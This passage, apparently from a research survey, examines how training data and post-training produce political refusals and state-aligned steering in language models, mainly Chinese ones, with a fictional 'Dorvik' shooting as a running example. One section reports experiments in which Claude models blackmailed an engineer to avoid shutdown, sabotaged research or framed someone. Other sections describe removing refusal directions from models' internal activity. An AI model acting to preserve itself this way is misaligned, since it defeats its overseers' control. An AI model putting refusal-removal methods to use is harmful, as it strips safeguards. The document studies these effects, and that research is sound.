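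A missing fact can also look like a changed value. Suppose a model condemns governments that shoot strikers, but its training data left out the shooting at Dorvik. Asked to assess the Dorvik government, it may praise the new harbour and omit the shooting. Its answer is more favourable than that of a model trained on reports of the shooting, although both would apply the same principle. To tell the difference, a researcher could put the newspaper reports in the prompt and ask again. If the model now condemns the government, it had lacked only the facts. If it defends the soldiers, its training had also affected its judgement. This test is feasible, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use biological facts supplied in the prompt.

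Several studies link a model's politics to those of its training text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the stances in public training corpora with those of the models trained on them and found a correlation of 0.88 across eight policy issues. A correlation can't show what would happen if someone removed one side. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) tested the effect of training text directly by continuing the pretraining of two older models on left-leaning or right-leaning text, which shifted their answers to political questions. In one model, text from social media shifted the answers on social issues more than twice as far as text from news outlets. Like Waight and colleagues' experiment with scripted Chinese news, this study tested only the effect of adding text, not of removing it.

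Such leanings may outlast post-training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) studied reward models, which developers build from pretrained models and use to score replies during post-training. The reward models kept value biases from pretraining. Training on large amounts of human preference data narrowed the differences between these models but didn't readily remove them. A bias in the original corpus could therefore influence a chatbot twice, through its own pretraining and through the reward model that scores its replies.

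Political associations thus seem to involve both facts and values. An untested prediction of the hypothesis is that a censor can hide an event by deleting the reports, but would do more to change how a model judges strikers in general by flooding the corpus with approved commentary.

### A model pretrained without one viewpoint

A direct test would require pretraining at least two models from scratch, one of them on a corpus without a particular viewpoint, and measuring their values before and after the same post-training. No such experiment appears to have been published. Tice and colleagues used a similar design, but their filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, favourable or not, which leaves a model with little to base a judgement on rather than with one side's account, as removing a viewpoint would.

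The nearest political experiment varies the opinions in post-training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They trained three base models on 11 versions of the answers, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They measured the result as

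agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of a model's answers that match the majority in each group. A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with both equally often.

When models answered without first reasoning in writing, they usually exaggerated the majority view in their training data. If 70% of the examples gave the Democratic answer, a model would typically agree with Democrats more than 70% of the time. The preference also carried over, more weakly, to questions the training hadn't covered, so the models had learned something broader than a list of answers. Other models picked up the preference by learning from these models' output on tasks with no opinion questions, which is another problem for a filter that looks for stated opinions.

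Further training on an equal mixture undid the preference when it used example replies, bringing the model back to about 0.5 whatever its starting point. When it used ranked pairs, the model stayed close to where it had been. Researchers testing a viewpoint missing from pretraining would therefore need to try more than one kind of post-training, or their result might reflect only the method they chose.

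It would also need a version of the corpus that lacked the viewpoint but kept the facts. For Dorvik, the researchers could rewrite the strikers' newspapers as plain chronicles, with the date and the death toll but no condemnation. If a model trained on the chronicles judged the shooting as the uncensored model did, the facts would have been enough to produce that judgement. If it judged the soldiers more favourably, the missing opinions would have mattered too. A third corpus, with the same amount of unrelated text removed, would show how much of any change came from training on less text.

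*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* describes controlled experiments on the makeup of pretraining text as computationally prohibitive at the scale needed for reliable statistics, which may be true for large models and many repeated runs. A small version with four models would cost about $140,000, based on Tice and colleagues' estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train from start to finish. Sorting the documents may be harder than paying for the training. A filter can find most texts about a strike by searching for names and dates, but to remove one viewpoint it would have to identify which side each writer was on, including writers who never say, like the shopkeeper.

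## How refusal training works and what it leaves in place

A developer who can't or doesn't want to sort a corpus by viewpoint can leave it as it is and train the model afterward to decline certain questions, as with the model that won't discuss the Dorvik shooting. This training adds a new response to those questions, but most of the evidence suggests that it leaves the model's underlying knowledge largely intact.

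### From request to refusal

When someone asks the refusing model what happened in Dorvik in June 1987, it processes the whole question before it writes anything. Its internal activity represents the subject of the question, and this strengthens a second signal, for declining, which makes "I'm sorry" the most probable opening. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, so after the apology it is likely to continue with "but I can't discuss that", as nearly all the apologies in its training examples did.

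In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the internal activity of 13 open-weight chat models on harmful and harmless instructions. In each model they found one direction of activity on which refusal largely depended. Removing it made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, after the direction was added, one model refused to list three health benefits of yoga because it said yoga could be dangerous. Qi and colleagues (2024) argued that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply.

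Later work has complicated both findings. *Which Words a Model Fears* (November 2026) examined words that make a model more likely to refuse when someone inserts them into a text. Across eight models, counteracting a single direction removed between 41% and 92% of the extra refusals. Random directions of the same size changed the refusal rate by at most 2 percentage points. The single direction therefore has a real and specific effect, but in at least one model it explained less than half of the increase.

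*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarizes two 2025 revisions to earlier work on refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found that many directions, not just one, can produce refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that a model has separate signals for recognizing a request as harmful and for declining it. The first appears as the model reads the end of the instruction, and the second just afterwards. When a user tricks a model into complying, the second signal fails but the first can remain, so the model may still classify the request as harmful while helping with it.

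A reply's opening words don't always show whether the model will refuse. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) noticed that a model may start with "I'm happy to help" and then decline. They therefore scored several tokens at the start of each reply, from −1 for full compliance to 1 for full refusal, and gave a 0 to replies that contained both compliance and refusal phrases.

Some refusals come from separate filters that many chatbots use to check the user's message or the model's reply, rather than from the model itself. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, tried to tell the two apart in 156,486 replies about political figures. They attributed error messages and refusals whose exact text recurred often to filters, and refusals in varied wording to the model's own training. But training on a fixed refusal can teach a model to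 repeat it word for word, so this method can mistake the model's refusals for a filter's. An auditor who can run a copy of the model without the company's filters can tell much more reliably which refusals come from the model.

### Why the facts usually survive

The probability that a model gives a particular reply y to a question x is the product of its probabilities for each token:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

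Suppose that before refusal training, the model began its answer about Dorvik with "In" 60% of the time and usually went on to "In June 1987, soldiers fired on dockworkers". After the training, it begins with "In" only 0.6% of the time. The full account is now 100 times less likely, even if the probability of each later word, given the words before it, is unchanged. The refusal examples don't directly train those later probabilities, because none of their replies contains the words "In June 1987, soldiers". The training can still shift them indirectly, since all the probabilities depend on the same parameters.

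Jain and colleagues proposed a general version of this account in 2023. They fine-tuned small models on artificial tasks whose workings they could inspect, and found that fine-tuning rarely altered the models' existing abilities. It usually added a thin layer on top, which they called a "wrapper", that made the abilities look as if they had changed. A little further training on a related task could bring back an ability that seemed lost.

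Nobody can inspect a commercial chatbot as completely as those small models, so later evidence for the account is less direct. Some of it comes from Anthropic, which trains its Claude models to follow a "constitution", a statement of how they should behave and why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) taught models about the constitution using either documents resembling pretraining text or the same material rewritten as questions and answers. The documents worked better on tests of factual recall, whatever their style. The two formats were closer on open-ended questions, which depend more on behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models are used to absorbing facts from documents, and that conversations mostly teach them how to use what they know. If so, training a model on conversations that end in refusals is a poor way to change what it knows.

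The thin-layer account describes what usually happens. A developer could probably make post-training change a model more deeply by using more of it or by targeting the knowledge itself, as unlearning does. A model that refuses to state a fact also may not know it, since a model can learn to refuse questions about an event missing from its pretraining data.

### Models that skip their reasoning

Cyberey and Evans found a less visible kind of refusal in three of the smaller models that DeepSeek released alongside R1, its reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. DeepSeek "distilled" the smaller models from R1 by training existing models on about 800,000 examples. The three that Cyberey and Evans tested were all built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They used 513 harmful prompts, 500 harmless ones and 1,455 that researchers expected the Chinese Communist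 Party to object to.

The models often left the reasoning section empty on the political prompts and went straight to an answer. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures Cyberey and Evans report.

| Model size | Refused harmful prompts | Refused political prompts | Skipped reasoning on political prompts | Skipped reasoning on political prompts without a refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
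| 1.5 billion parameters | 6.6% | 25.0% | 59.8% | 35.0% |
| 7 billion | 23.0% | 32.4% | 75.3% | 43.8% |
| 32 billion | 25.7% | 43.6% | 74.8% | 33.2% |

The models skipped their reasoning on at most about 5% of harmful prompts and 3% of harmless ones. Cyberey and Evans write that "more than 44%" of outputs for political prompts had neither reasoning nor a refusal phrase, but their table shows 33% to 44% of all political prompts. The "more than 44%" fits if it refers only to outputs that skipped reasoning, since 44% to 59% of those had no refusal phrase.

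The models seem to have learned two ways of refusing. When the largest one refused a harmful prompt, it reasoned first about 90% of the time, and in a published example one of the models refers to guidelines that the request might break. When it refused a political prompt, it skipped its reasoning about 95% of the time. The first token of the reasoning section shows whether the model will reason or skip it. A model that skips its reasoning can't consider arguments for and against answering, at least not in writing.

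The outright refusals were often about controversial historical events or criticism of political leaders. When the models skipped their reasoning but still answered, the prompts tended to be about challenges to China's sovereignty, and the answers often followed the government's position. Someone who looks only for apologies would count these steered answers as normal replies.

The percentages don't show how often the models would decline political questions in general. The questions in one of the two sources of political prompts were chosen because an earlier Qwen model had refused them. *R1dacted*, a separate analysis by Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), reports that many prompts in the other source were unsafe as well as political. An OpenAI model, o3-mini-high, declined about 83% of them. But unsafe content is a weaker explanation for the contrast in reasoning, because the distilled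 models rarely skipped their reasoning on prompts that were harmful but not political.

Cyberey and Evans also weakened the internal signal that accompanied the skipped reasoning. In their published examples, a model then gave reasons why the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests are taboo in China, including government censorship. The model therefore already had this knowledge and had been withholding it.

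A second example is harder to interpret. Asked about Taiwan's independence, the model at first skipped its reasoning and supported the One-China principle, which holds that Taiwan is part of China. When the researchers weakened the signal, it reasoned and called the issue complex. When they pushed further in the same direction, it called Taiwan an independent nation. The experiment can't show which of these answers, if any, reflects a view the model held before its political training. Its opinion changed with the strength of the intervention, so changing a model's internal activity is better for finding facts that survived training than for finding an original set of values.

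### Refusals that only some models share

A refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square and a refusal to explain how to build a bomb can come from the same kind of training. Naseh and colleagues distinguish the two by comparing models. They call a refusal "global censorship" if other developers' models also refuse, as they do with weapons or child abuse material, and "local censorship" if those models discuss the subject.

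To collect examples of local censorship in R1, the researchers drew up a list of 96 sensitive topics from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. They gathered questions on these topics from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, then removed any that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe or harmful. R1 censored about 10,030 of the remaining English questions, and these became the dataset.

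Only 2.7% of the censored replies were explicit refusals. The other 97.3% were template-like statements favourable to China. The model had skipped its reasoning in both kinds. Because of how the questions were selected, they can't be used to estimate how common censorship is, so Naseh and colleagues also wrote 30 new questions for each topic. R1 censored its answers to every question on 66 of the 96 topics. It was more open about a few others, including the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to mass famine around 1960, on which it censored two-thirds of its answers.

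The distinction between global and local depends on the reference models, and all three were American. If Naseh and colleagues had used three Chinese models instead, many of the same replies might have counted as global. Whether developers agree on a restriction also doesn't prove that it is justified or political. The comparison is still useful for finding restrictions that one company or country has added, because it filters out the ones that the models share.

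Two further results suggest that R1's censorship comes mostly from its post-training and not from missing text. Naseh and colleagues put the 10,030 questions to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, and it censored only 13.4% of them. When they translated the questions, R1 censored 99.6% in Chinese and 81.3% in Korean, but only 61.2% in Farsi. The dataset included only English questions that R1 had censored, so some drop in other languages was likely, but that doesn't explain the wide gap between Chinese and Farsi. Naseh and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's training emphasized some languages less than others. Missing text would be an odd explanation, since the corpus would have to cover Chinese politics better in Farsi than in Chinese.

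They then tested how many examples a model needs to learn this behaviour. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples, adding up to 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 added, the model censored its answers to 95.5% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It scored 81% on a mathematics test and 43% on a science test, compared with 85% and 42% when they added none. Ten examples that all used the same refusal sentence had a stronger effect than 30 varied ones, leading the model to censor its answers to 98.5% of the questions.

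This fits the thin-layer account well, because about 3% of a small training set changed how the model treated a whole subject while its other abilities stayed almost the same. The test didn't measure what the model still knew about Taiwan, but thirty stock answers are very little text for erasing facts learned in pretraining, so it's more likely that the model learned an added response. However, as the number of Taiwan examples grew, the model also censored more questions about other Chinese political topics and more often skipped its reasoning on unrelated science questions.

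The two studies of DeepSeek's models disagree about how much the distilled models censor. Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions to six distilled models, including the three that Cyberey and Evans tested, and found censorship in at most 0.3% of replies. Part of the gap is probably due to different prompts, since Naseh and colleagues had removed unsafe ones. Small differences in formatting could also matter, because the first token of the reasoning section strongly affects the reply. Neither explanation has been tested. Until someone runs both sets of prompts under the same conditions, the R1 results are firmer evidence of political censorship than those from the distilled models.

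### Whether refusing teaches a value

A refusal reveals very little about why the model is declining. A model could say "I can't discuss what happened in Dorvik" whether it condemns the shooting, approves of it, or has no consistent judgement. Training on that sentence rewards all three equally, so refusal examples can change what a model does without favouring any particular view of soldiers and strikers.

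A value has to hold across many different prompts, and refusals often don't. This weakens the argument that declining is itself a choice, and that a model which reliably declines to help with weapons therefore has a value in the only sense that behaviour can establish. R1's refusals depended on the language of the question. A person who objected to helping with weapons would presumably object whatever the format of the answer, but *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that models refuse less on a test of hazardous knowledge when they have to answer with a single letter.

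One-sided refusals could still teach values indirectly. Suppose that in the developer's examples, the model declines every question about the dead dockworkers but answers questions about the soldiers' bravery. No single example contains an opinion, but together they favour the army. A model might learn that attitude from the pattern, since Wu and colleagues' models learned beliefs from reactions that never stated them. Nobody appears to have tested this with refusals.

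Kutasov and colleagues came close to testing whether examples of declining are enough. They started with fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models sometimes behaved badly. In one, a model working as an office assistant learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and it could blackmail him to prevent this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

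The researchers trained the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which an assistant always declined to do the harmful thing, but misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then generated new replies under instructions that encouraged the assistant to reason about its ethics, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant also declined in these examples but more often explained why, and misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

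Both sets of examples showed the same choice, so the choice alone can't explain the difference. The number of examples can't explain it either, because the pattern was similar when the researchers limited every set to 8,000. But the extra instructions may have improved the replies in other ways, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of giving reasons.

Results on other tests reveal more about values. Training on situations like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in broader audits. It worked better to train on examples in which the assistant faced no temptation itself but gave careful advice, in line with the constitution, to a user facing an ethical dilemma. Training on 3 million tokens of these examples matched the results of 85 million tokens of test-like examples with reasons, and the resulting model also scored best on the audits. When the researchers left out the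 step in which Claude revised each piece of advice to fit the constitution better, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. The quality of the reasons in the advice probably matters a great deal, since advice about a dilemma is not much use without them.

Kutasov and colleagues also investigated why the original safety training had failed. That training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, but in the dilemmas the model acted on its own with software tools. They concluded that where the training had gaps, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI in such a story would behave. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training the underlying model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI, none of them aimed at these tests, reduced the misbehavior, much as similar documents had in Tice and colleagues' experiment.

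The same could happen with a restricted political subject. A model that declines direct questions about Dorvik might agree to write a play about a port strike. Its refusal examples would give it little guidance on how to portray the soldiers, so it would have to rely on the associations it learned from the newspapers. If the papers had called the strikers rioters, the play could do so too.

Teaching a model reasons doesn't guarantee that it adopts them. Even after training on the constitution, Kutasov and colleagues' models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and the gap remained in the finished Claude Opus 4.5. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training in general "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often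 change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Other recent results are more encouraging. OpenAI found signs that rewarding helpful and ethical behaviour in realistic settings makes a model's alignment more robust. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design post-training to reduce ten problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results don't necessarily contradict Lindsey, because Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing tests measure well, while a model's character has to hold in situations that nobody has thought to test. They show that post-training can change behaviour well beyond its own examples. Refusal training is less likely to do this when its examples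 contain only the decision to decline.

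## Models trained to give approved answers instead of refusing

Post-training can also change what an answer contains. The developer of the model that won't discuss Dorvik could instead train it to give an approved answer, such as that a labour dispute disrupted the port in June 1987 and the authorities restored order. A test that only counts refusals would then rate the model as uncensored.

DeepSeek's R1 already gave far more steered answers than refusals, and an update in 2025 made the steering more obvious. According to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), when asked to list China's territorial disputes in the South China Sea, the original model gave a detailed answer that leaned slightly towards the official view. The updated model first called China's claims "well grounded in history and jurisprudence", then praised the country's approach as peaceful.

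### Counting refusals and outright errors

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. They tested most of the models in 2023 and the rest in 2025, usually asking each question in 100 separate conversations. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

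They also counted "completely inaccurate" replies, which did not convey the key parts of the correct answer. A reply about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. About 22% of DeepSeek's replies were completely inaccurate, compared with 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and 6% to 10% for the American models tested.

One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology. Like the regatta in Dorvik, this could be an invention that fills a gap in the model's knowledge. Pan and Xu acknowledge that such errors can come from sparse training data as well as content filtering.

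Neither measure detects steering well. Pan and Xu identified refusals by the length of the reply and by phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot". A reply saying that Gao Yu is a journalist and that the police were right to arrest her would count as neither a refusal nor an error.

### Scoring refusal and steering separately

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) scored nine open-weight models separately for refusal and steering. The main test had 32 English prompts on eight subjects that are sensitive in China, worded from neutral to provocative. Each was paired with a similar prompt about another part of the world. For example, the Tiananmen Square killings were matched with the shooting of students at Kent State University in Ohio. Another 16 prompts were Chinese versions of the more hostile questions about China.

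An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated each answer from 1 (neutral and informative) to 5 (official talking points that deny established facts). The table gives the results for the 16 Chinese prompts. The steering score is the average rating, excluding refusals.

| Model | Developer | Refusals out of 16 | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 4 | 4.83 |
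| Qwen3.5-4B | Alibaba | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Alibaba | 0 | 5.00 |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B | OpenBMB | 0 | 4.38 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | Zhipu | 4 | 3.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | DeepSeek | 2 | 3.54 |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 4 | 1.83 |
| GLM-4-9B | Zhipu | 3 | 1.08 |

Alibaba released the Qwen models in the order shown, between September 2024 and February 2026. Refusals rose from one to four and then fell to zero, while steering reached the top of the scale. An auditor who counted only refusals would rank Qwen3.5 as the most open Qwen model in the table. The same auditor would rank GLM-4 among the more censored models, although its answers were close to neutral.

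All nine models scored about 1 on the parallel prompts, so they don't defend every government in this way. But Frank doesn't describe a version of these prompts in Chinese. The high scores in the table may therefore reflect the language of the question as well as its subject.

The evidence for a trend within the Qwen series is thin. Small sets of prompts can be misleading, as Frank found when screening 46 models for signs that they censored China more than the parallel cases. With eight prompts, one version of Moonshot's Kimi seemed to censor China 88 percentage points more often, but with 32 prompts the gap was 9 points. In the larger test, only four of the 38 models with usable results had a gap above 20 points, and one of those was Amazon's Nova.

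Another weakness is the use of Gemini as the judge. In a related task, Gemini labelled 43 of 96 answers as politically evasive, but a human reviewer agreed with only 14 of those labels, so Frank treats the steering scores as rough rankings. Two human reviewers checked Chinese-language answers from four of the models. They classed 94% of Qwen2.5's answers and 78% of DeepSeek's as propaganda, but none of GLM-4's. They didn't review Qwen3.5, so its perfect score is based only on Gemini's judgment.

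The human review also suggests that Qwen2.5 was already steering nearly all its answers in 2024, which left little room for steering to increase. There is stronger evidence that a model can steer almost all its answers while refusing almost no questions.

### Recognizing a subject and deciding how to respond

The title of Frank's paper refers to two steps. "Detection" is recognizing that a prompt concerns a sensitive subject, and "routing" is what the model has learned to do next, such as answering, refusing or repeating an official account. Frank argues that nearly all models can detect sensitive subjects and that post-training determines the routing.

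To test detection, Frank trained simple classifiers on each model's internal activity at the end of a prompt. They separated 24 sensitive prompts from 24 matched ones on other subjects without a mistake. This is weak evidence, because a classifier that can adjust about 4,000 numbers to sort 48 examples can fit almost any division of them. The classifiers also scored 100% when Frank shuffled the labels at random.

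A better test was to train the classifier on five sensitive subjects and see whether it recognized a sixth. Accuracy was between 94% and 100% in the eight models tested, compared with about 50% when the labels were shuffled. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 99%, as high as Qwen2.5, although it steered far less. The ability to recognize sensitive Chinese subjects therefore doesn't explain why some models give official answers and others don't.

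GLM-Z1 is the clearest example of the second step. It gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 English prompts, including provocative ones about Tiananmen Square, but refused questions in Chinese about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong, even though it had the information.

Frank also cites Yi-1.5, another Chinese model, which recognized the sensitive subjects but almost never refused to discuss them. Frank concludes that its developer never trained it to censor those subjects. But Yi is not among the nine models with steering scores, and by Frank's own argument a low refusal rate can't show that a model is uncensored.

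Frank then altered the internal activity of four models. The difference between a model's average activity on sensitive prompts and on the matched ones gives a direction v, scaled to length 1. The intervention replaces the activity h with

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

where α is the strength. At α = 1, this removes the part of the activity that lies along v. At α = 8, it leaves −7 times the original amount, which reverses the signal.

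Frank reports that three of the models answered accurately once the intervention had removed the censorship, but the change was small. Human reviewers rated 15 of these models' 32 answers as accurate before the intervention and 17 afterwards, while the number of evasive answers fell from 6 to 4.

The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but confused one event with another, for example describing Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen. Only 1 of its 96 answers was accurate. Frank thinks its factual knowledge is tied to the signal for political sensitivity. Altering the signal for harmful requests caused no such substitutions, which supports this explanation. But Frank altered the political signal at strengths from 2 to 20, all of which reverse it, and the reversal may have caused some of the confusion. The evidence that recognition and response are separate is therefore stronger than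 the evidence that a model giving steered answers always has the accurate knowledge.

### Descriptions of photographs

A much larger study, *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern in models that process images. It collected 21,708 replies from seven Chinese models and two others. Most of the prompts asked for a description of a photograph, such as the one of a man standing in front of tanks in Beijing in 1989. Some gave only the name of a person or event. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each reply refused and, separately, whether it advanced the Chinese government's account.

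| Model, in order of release | Refused | Advanced the official account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Each row summarizes 2,412 replies, so the differences between these models are much more reliable than those in Frank's test. The evidence for a trend is weaker, because four values will fall in ascending order by chance one time in 24. The models also differ in size, and the last one has a different architecture.

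Qwen3.5-9B gave an official answer to every Chinese prompt in Frank's study but to only a third of the prompts in Yang and colleagues' study, mainly because the tests differed. Frank used hostile political questions in Chinese, while Yang and colleagues mostly asked for neutral descriptions, half of them in English. Across all nine models, 36.5% of replies used official framing when the prompt named the subject, compared with 9.8% when the same subject appeared in a photograph, where a model may not recognize the person and so can't reframe them.

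The most common technique was to replace a sensitive description with a harmless one. Models described a column of tanks as a military parade and a detention facility as a vocational training centre. A search for typical refusal phrases caught 73% of refusals but only 4.6% of these reframed replies.

Yang and colleagues checked their judge, Claude, against three human experts on 200 replies. Claude was usually right when it flagged official framing, but it found only 44% of the cases that most of the experts identified, so the percentages in the table are probably too low. Frank's judge, by contrast, tended to flag political evasion where people didn't. The experts often disagreed about framing, so neither study has a precise standard.

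### How common steering is in newer models

The German company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark in September 2026 that sorts answers into balanced accounts, official positions, evasions and refusals. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that the company put 967 hand-picked questions on sensitive subjects to six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Between 17% and 41% of their answers were balanced, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92% for Mistral Small. Jarvis AI points out that Aleph Alpha sells AI to governments and companies as an alternative to foreign systems, so it benefits from results like these.

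Some Chinese models still refuse questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of those Aleph Alpha asked. Its answers can also be strongly partisan. *Model Audit*, which excluded refusals, puts DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of giving the more pro-China answer at about 40 times those of the average model. A developer can evidently train one model both to refuse and to give approved answers.

Alibaba's models also still censor heavily. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) describes a test in which the company Interpretic AI put Pan and Xu's questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese. An AI judge, which Interpretic hasn't named, classed 98 of 113 answers to sensitive questions as censored. Interpretic also publishes a version of the model with the censorship removed.

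Steering can extend to questions that don't mention China. When Aleph Alpha asked about censorship in the United States, Qwen 3.6 began with a fairly balanced description and ended by defending China's approach to the internet. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* found similar digressions when DeepSeek V3.2 answered questions about human rights in Estonia and press freedom in the United States. An audit limited to questions about Tiananmen Square and Taiwan would miss these digressions.

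But a model's country of origin doesn't determine its answers. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights. It answered that China does, and that the United Nations, journalists and researchers had documented the violations extensively. An earlier Zhipu model, GLM-4, was the least steered of the nine models Frank tested.

### What Chinese rules require

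China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. According to Pan and Xu, companies must make sure their training data is lawful and prevent illegal content by screening it and retraining their models. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image.

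Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment before release, and their providers must register the algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The agency says that 238 services completed registration in 2024. In 2025 it ran a three-month enforcement campaign and reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved the software that blocks politically sensitive content.

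The rules give developers a reason to prefer steering to refusal, because an approved answer promotes the required values as well as avoiding prohibited content. According to a Carnegie Endowment report that Pan and Xu quote, the agency's auditors looked for "high rates of appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions, so a model that always declined might not satisfy them. But the Measures had been in force for a year when Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so they alone can't explain why later Qwen models refused less.

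They also don't clearly apply to every model people download. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* notes that Article 2 exempts research and applications that don't serve the public in mainland China. It also found no provision on publishing a model's parameters. Developers may simply publish the same model they use for their domestic services, which would carry the restrictions abroad.

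Pan and Xu looked for signs that the rules had changed the models. Of the four Chinese models, ChatGLM refused least, and it was the only one whose tested version was released before the Measures took effect. This would fit the rules having increased refusals, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu suggest that its academic origins could also explain the difference.

### What the language of the question reveals

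Pan and Xu compared refusals in Chinese and English to judge how much of the censorship comes from the training corpus. If models refuse because they learned from the censored Chinese web, they should refuse more often in Chinese than in English. They did, but the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu conclude that training data can't explain the whole gap between Chinese and American models.

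Pan and Xu also compared refusals on 30 less sensitive questions, where the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller. The smaller gap makes it unlikely that the Chinese models refused more because they were less capable or because Chinese customers wanted something different. It is consistent with deliberate restriction of particular subjects, although Pan and Xu stress that their study can't prove that regulation was the cause.

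Language matters more for steering. In Yang and colleagues' study, Chinese models advanced the official account in 18.7% of replies to Chinese prompts and 7.1% of replies to English ones. The two non-Chinese models, from Meta and the French company Mistral, also did so more often in Chinese (6.4%) than in English (1.6%). Neither company has an obvious reason to train its models to support the Chinese government, so the difference more likely comes from the Chinese text in their training data, as the experiment that added scripted news to Llama suggests.

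The Chinese part of the corpus can still influence a model's answers in English, because some of what a model learns in one language carries over to others. Post-training can also affect answers differently across languages, as it seems to have done in R1. For a similar reason, Yang and colleagues don't use differences between languages to separate the influence of the corpus from that of post-training.

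### The same answer from either stage

Suppose a model replies that the authorities restored order in Dorvik after a labour dispute. Its developer may have taught it that sentence in post-training, or it may have learned the account from newspapers that printed nothing else. The wording would be the same in both cases, and even an obvious falsehood wouldn't show which had happened. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3 models frequently make false statements about the Tiananmen protests and Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. A model could make such statements because it was trained not to reveal the facts or because it never learned them.

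The developer's nationality is not a reliable guide to whether a model will give government-approved answers, either. Aleph Alpha found the Chinese government's line in 17% of the answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American company Nvidia. It suspects the cause is the post-training data, in which DeepSeek and Qwen models had generated about 3,500 of 9.3 million examples. Jarvis AI cautions that this explanation is Aleph Alpha's interpretation. If it is correct, Nvidia unintentionally passed on another developer's steering.

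Comparing a model before and after post-training gives better evidence than reading its answers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained the base version of Qwen2.5 to match the internal activity of the chat version on harmless text. The match held on other subjects but broke down on politically sensitive prompts about China. It did not break down in the same way for a pair of Llama 2 models. This suggests that something changed during Qwen's post-training, but doesn't show what the base model had already learned from its training data.

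## Telling missing knowledge from withheld knowledge

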